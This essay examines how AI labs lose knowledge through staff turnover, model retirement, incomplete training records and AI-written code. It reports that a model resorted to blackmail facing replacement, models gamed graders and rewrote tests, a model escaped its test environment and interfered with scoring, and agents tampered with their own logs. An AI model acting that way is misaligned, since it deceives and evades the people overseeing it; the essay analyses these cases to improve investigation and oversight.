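The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. These figures cover whole companies, so turnover on safety teams may be higher or lower. Small labs can lose a large share of their senior people quickly. Axios reported that Lilian Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines Lab within a year. It also warned that frequent departures disrupt research that depends on institutional knowledge. That is plausible, but Axios gives no example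 of something a lab can no longer do.

How well departing researchers hand over their work probably matters more than how many leave, but neither Kokotajlo's estimate nor SignalFire's figures measure this. Before a researcher leaves, a lab could test the handover by asking a colleague to repeat the researcher's main experiment from the files alone. The researcher could then fill any gaps.

### When a company withdraws a model

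Most people use the leading models over the internet, on the developer's computers, so when the developer withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer repeat their experiments on it. OpenAI caused an early dispute about this in March 2023, when it gave three days' notice that it would end support for Codex, a model that writes computer code.

The AI Snake Oil blog post *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* found 96 computer science papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts, and described this as an undercount. OpenAI recommended a newer model, but repeating an experiment on it cannot settle whether the old result was right, because a different answer could come from the change of model or from a mistake in the original paper.

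OpenAI pointed out that Codex had always been a free trial version with tight limits on its use. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) reports that, after complaints, Sam Altman said the company would keep supporting it for researchers. Most researchers still lost easy access, since they had to apply and OpenAI promised access only "for a limited period of time". OpenAI's status page entry *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a 15-minute fault in one of the Codex models that June, so OpenAI still had the model and was running it more than two months after the announced shutdown.

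Claims that a model is lost often don't distinguish between outsiders losing access to it and the lab losing its weights. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which describes a collection of AI-written texts, calls the original GPT-3 from 2020 "probably lost forever". It may be lost to outside researchers, but only OpenAI knows whether it kept the weights.

AI companies now routinely retire models. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) cites a list of 22 retirements at three companies, with a median time from release to retirement of about 16.4 months. Scientific publishing is slow by comparison. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched biomedical abstracts for the names of the 50 models researchers used most. In 42% of the mentions, the model had already been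 retired when the paper came out or had a retirement date within the next two years. Of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 57 appeared after Anthropic had retired it.

*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models in one study became unavailable within about three months of the tests. The models' answers are still available, so readers can check the study's analysis, but they can't put new questions to those ten models.

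Safety findings also become harder to check once labs retire the models tested. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and Anthropic's report compared six of them. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 15 June 2026 as the retirement date for the two Claude models in that comparison, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. OpenAI had scheduled a third, o4-mini, to shut down on 23 October. Some cloud companies set their own dates and may keep the Claude models for longer. But an outsider who doubts the published results, or the finding that Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, can no longer simply repeat the tests through Anthropic.

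Researchers are also partly to blame for studies that nobody can repeat. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir et al., 2025) found eight studies that identified the model only as "ChatGPT" or "LLM", so preserving every model would not have helped anyone repeat them.

### Promises to keep the weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers future models that it deploys for "significant internal use". When Anthropic retires a model, it will interview the model about its development and use, and store the transcript with the company's own analysis in a post-deployment report. Anthropic's reasons included the value of research on past models and the discovery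 that some Claude models behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement.

Storing a model is far cheaper than keeping it available. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. To let the public use it, the company also has to reserve expensive chips and maintain the software around it. Anthropic says this cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it offers. It formally retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but made an exception by keeping it available. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying customers can still use the model, and researchers and developers can request API access. Anthropic did not promise to do the same for other models.

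The promise also leaves out some models that investigators might need. One of the three models in the security breaches that Anthropic reported in July 2026 was an internal research model. If Anthropic used that model only for experiments, that might not count as significant internal use. If Anthropic closed or another company bought it, the promise might end just when people had the most reason to examine its old models.

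Other companies appear to have promised less. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets out how much notice customers get before a model is shut down, normally at least six months for generally available models but as little as two weeks for previews. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after the shutdown date, which suggests that OpenAI keeps at least some weights for a time. Kim (2026) compared the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in *When the Model Retires*, and the only commitment to preserve weights he listed was Anthropic's. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi likewise wrote that the promise went beyond anything he had seen at other labs. Other companies may still keep their weights without promising to.

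Models with downloadable weights are safer from this kind of loss because copies exist outside the company. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* describes collections of AI-written texts that include no samples from most such models, because the models themselves could be archived.

Ku and Siddiqui explain that European law requires companies supplying high-risk AI systems to keep certain technical documents for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months, but does not require them to keep the model in working order. An investigator could therefore receive a complete description of a model but have no way to test it.

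### What stored weights leave out

Weights alone do not preserve everything that determines how a model behaves. *A Use Case Lens on Digital Cultural Heritage* (2025) notes that preserving AI also involves the training data, the infrastructure and supporting software such as the programming toolkit PyTorch. A commercial chatbot has other parts too, including the developer's standing instructions to the model and the filters that check its answers. A lab that kept only the weights might be able to run the model again but not to reproduce what a particular user saw.

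Small changes in the software used to access a model can stop an experiment from running. A version of Anthropic's programming interface dated October 2026 rejects any request that sets the "temperature", which controls how much a model varies its answers. Researchers often set it to zero to make results easier to repeat. Anyone repeating an old experiment that used this setting would need an older version of the interface as well as the old model.

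The weights also reveal little about how the model was trained. In the invented example, someone with the old weights could confirm that the model rewrites tests, but could not tell from the weights alone which grader had rewarded this or which other models had trained on the same task.

### Faults that Anthropic had not noticed

A lab may not know its own training history even while training is under way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, is an unusually frank account of this problem in the company's reinforcement learning environments. An environment consists of a task, the software in which the model attempts it, and the grader that scores the result.

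By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. It was also finding errors in the code that ran them, so in April it stopped all changes for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the pause it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. Some rewarded cheating, and others contained broken tasks or wrong settings. Anthropic returned them to use only after repairing them.

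The figure is alarming but hard to interpret. Anthropic did not say how many environments it had, how long the faulty ones had been in use or how much of the training used them. A task that no model can complete may waste computing power without teaching anything harmful, while one frequently used bad grader could do a lot of damage. The review also did not catch everything. Anthropic admits that its staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer.

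Anthropic also found that some training runs had accidentally taken the model's chain of thought into account. Labs try to avoid this because a model may learn to make its written reasoning look good while hiding why it acts as it does. Anthropic traced the mistake to several wrong settings and found other problems caused by "messy code accumulating over time". Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such accidents give a misleading picture of how well aligned current models are. A lab needs to know which runs contained the error to tell which models' reasoning it should trust less.

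Sometimes a lab never records the information. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that a setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters' blocking and their logging. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Anyone who later wanted to find dangerous requests would have had to search the raw transcripts.

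Anthropic had never known most of these things, but for later staff the result is much the same as if it had forgotten them. The same was true of the Fogbank impurity. The company deserves credit for publishing the review. Other labs may have similar faults that they have not found or disclosed.

### Records that help to trace a cause

Anthropic's investigations also show which records are useful after something goes wrong. The company says it did not know at first why its Claude 4 models had misbehaved in tests such as the blackmail scenario. It later concluded that the main cause was a gap in its safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and did not show the model using tools. Researchers ran a scaled-down version of this training on a smaller model and found that it reduced the misbehaviour only slightly. This experiment required suitable training data and working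 code, and could not have been done with only the weights of Claude 4.

In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that it knew were open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other computer systems and interfered with its own scoring. Earlier versions of the model and several public models did not behave as badly. Anthropic could run this experiment because it still had the faulty environments. If staff had deleted each one when they found the fault, the remaining tasks would have been safer, but the company could not have studied how the faulty ones affected a model.

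Checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training, are also useful. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier, changed the training environments and resumed from there.

| What an investigator wants to know | Records that would help |
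|---|---|
| Which tasks and graders did the model train on? | Dated copies of every environment, and a list of the versions in each training run |
| Did an error in the code or settings contribute? | The code and settings for each run, with every later change |
| When did the behaviour begin? | Regular checkpoints |
| Did a grader reward it? | Samples of the model's work, with their scores |
| Had anyone seen a warning? | Automatic alerts, and staff's reasons for dismissing them |
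| Would the suspected cause produce it again? | The training data and a version of the process that still runs |

With these records, the lab in the invented example could find the first checkpoint that rewrote tests and list the tasks the model had trained on shortly before. The scored samples would probably lead staff to the faulty grader. They could then train a small model with and without the task it graded to check whether that task was the cause. Without the records, they could only guess which of perhaps thousands of environments to examine.

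Keeping all these training records takes much more storage than keeping only the final weights, so a lab might reasonably keep fewer checkpoints as a model gets older. The lists, settings and reasons for decisions take up little space, and a lab has no good reason to discard them while anyone still uses the model. Anthropic's preservation promise covers the weights and the post-deployment report but does not mention these training records. Testing the finished model does not replace them. Anthropic says its audits before release did not indicate misalignment as severe as it later found when it investigated its 2026 security incidents.

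### Code that no employee wrote

Much of the software that trains and tests models now comes from other models. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's shared software in May 2026. This self-reported figure measures the amount of code, not who made the important decisions. Outside the labs, Kim studied only the changes that software developers made when companies retired models they relied on. An AI assistant was listed as co-author of 43% of those changes.

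An agent usually leaves a much fuller record of its work than a person does. The software that runs it can save every command and test result, along with the reasoning it writes as it works. A human engineer might spend a day trying six ways to repair a grader and record only the one that worked. If an agent did the same job and the lab kept the log, a colleague could read about the five failures a year later.

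But someone has to read and understand the log, and OpenAI's investigators in August 2026 had far more material than they could read. Anthropic says it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts before its July incidents.

The reasoning in a log can also be misleading. In 2025 Anthropic researchers put hints in test questions and checked whether models mentioned the hints they used in their reasoning. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. These were older models in an artificial test, so the percentages may not apply to current agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also tampered with logs of their own actions. A lab should therefore have separate software record what an agent does, in a place the agent cannot change, and treat the agent's explanation as useful but unproven.

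People may also learn less when an AI system does the work. In a randomised experiment published in 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% in a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without one. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill that someone supervising an agent most needs. But some participants who asked the assistant to explain things did well. The participants were also learning something new in a short session, so experienced engineers who direct agents on a system they already know might lose much less.

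Agents could leave labs unable to explain or repair their own systems, but so far this is only a fear. Anthropic did not say whether people or Claude wrote its "messy code", so that code is not clear evidence of the problem. Human programmers also leave behind plenty of code that their successors cannot understand. A newer model might explain an old program better than its original author could, and a lab that keeps its old weights could run the model that wrote it. That model would not remember the work, so it would have to start from the code and the log.

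Labs could gauge how serious the problem is by occasionally asking employees to repair an important system without help from an AI agent. If nobody can repair the grader that determines what a model learns, it is better to discover this in an exercise than when the grader fails during a training run.
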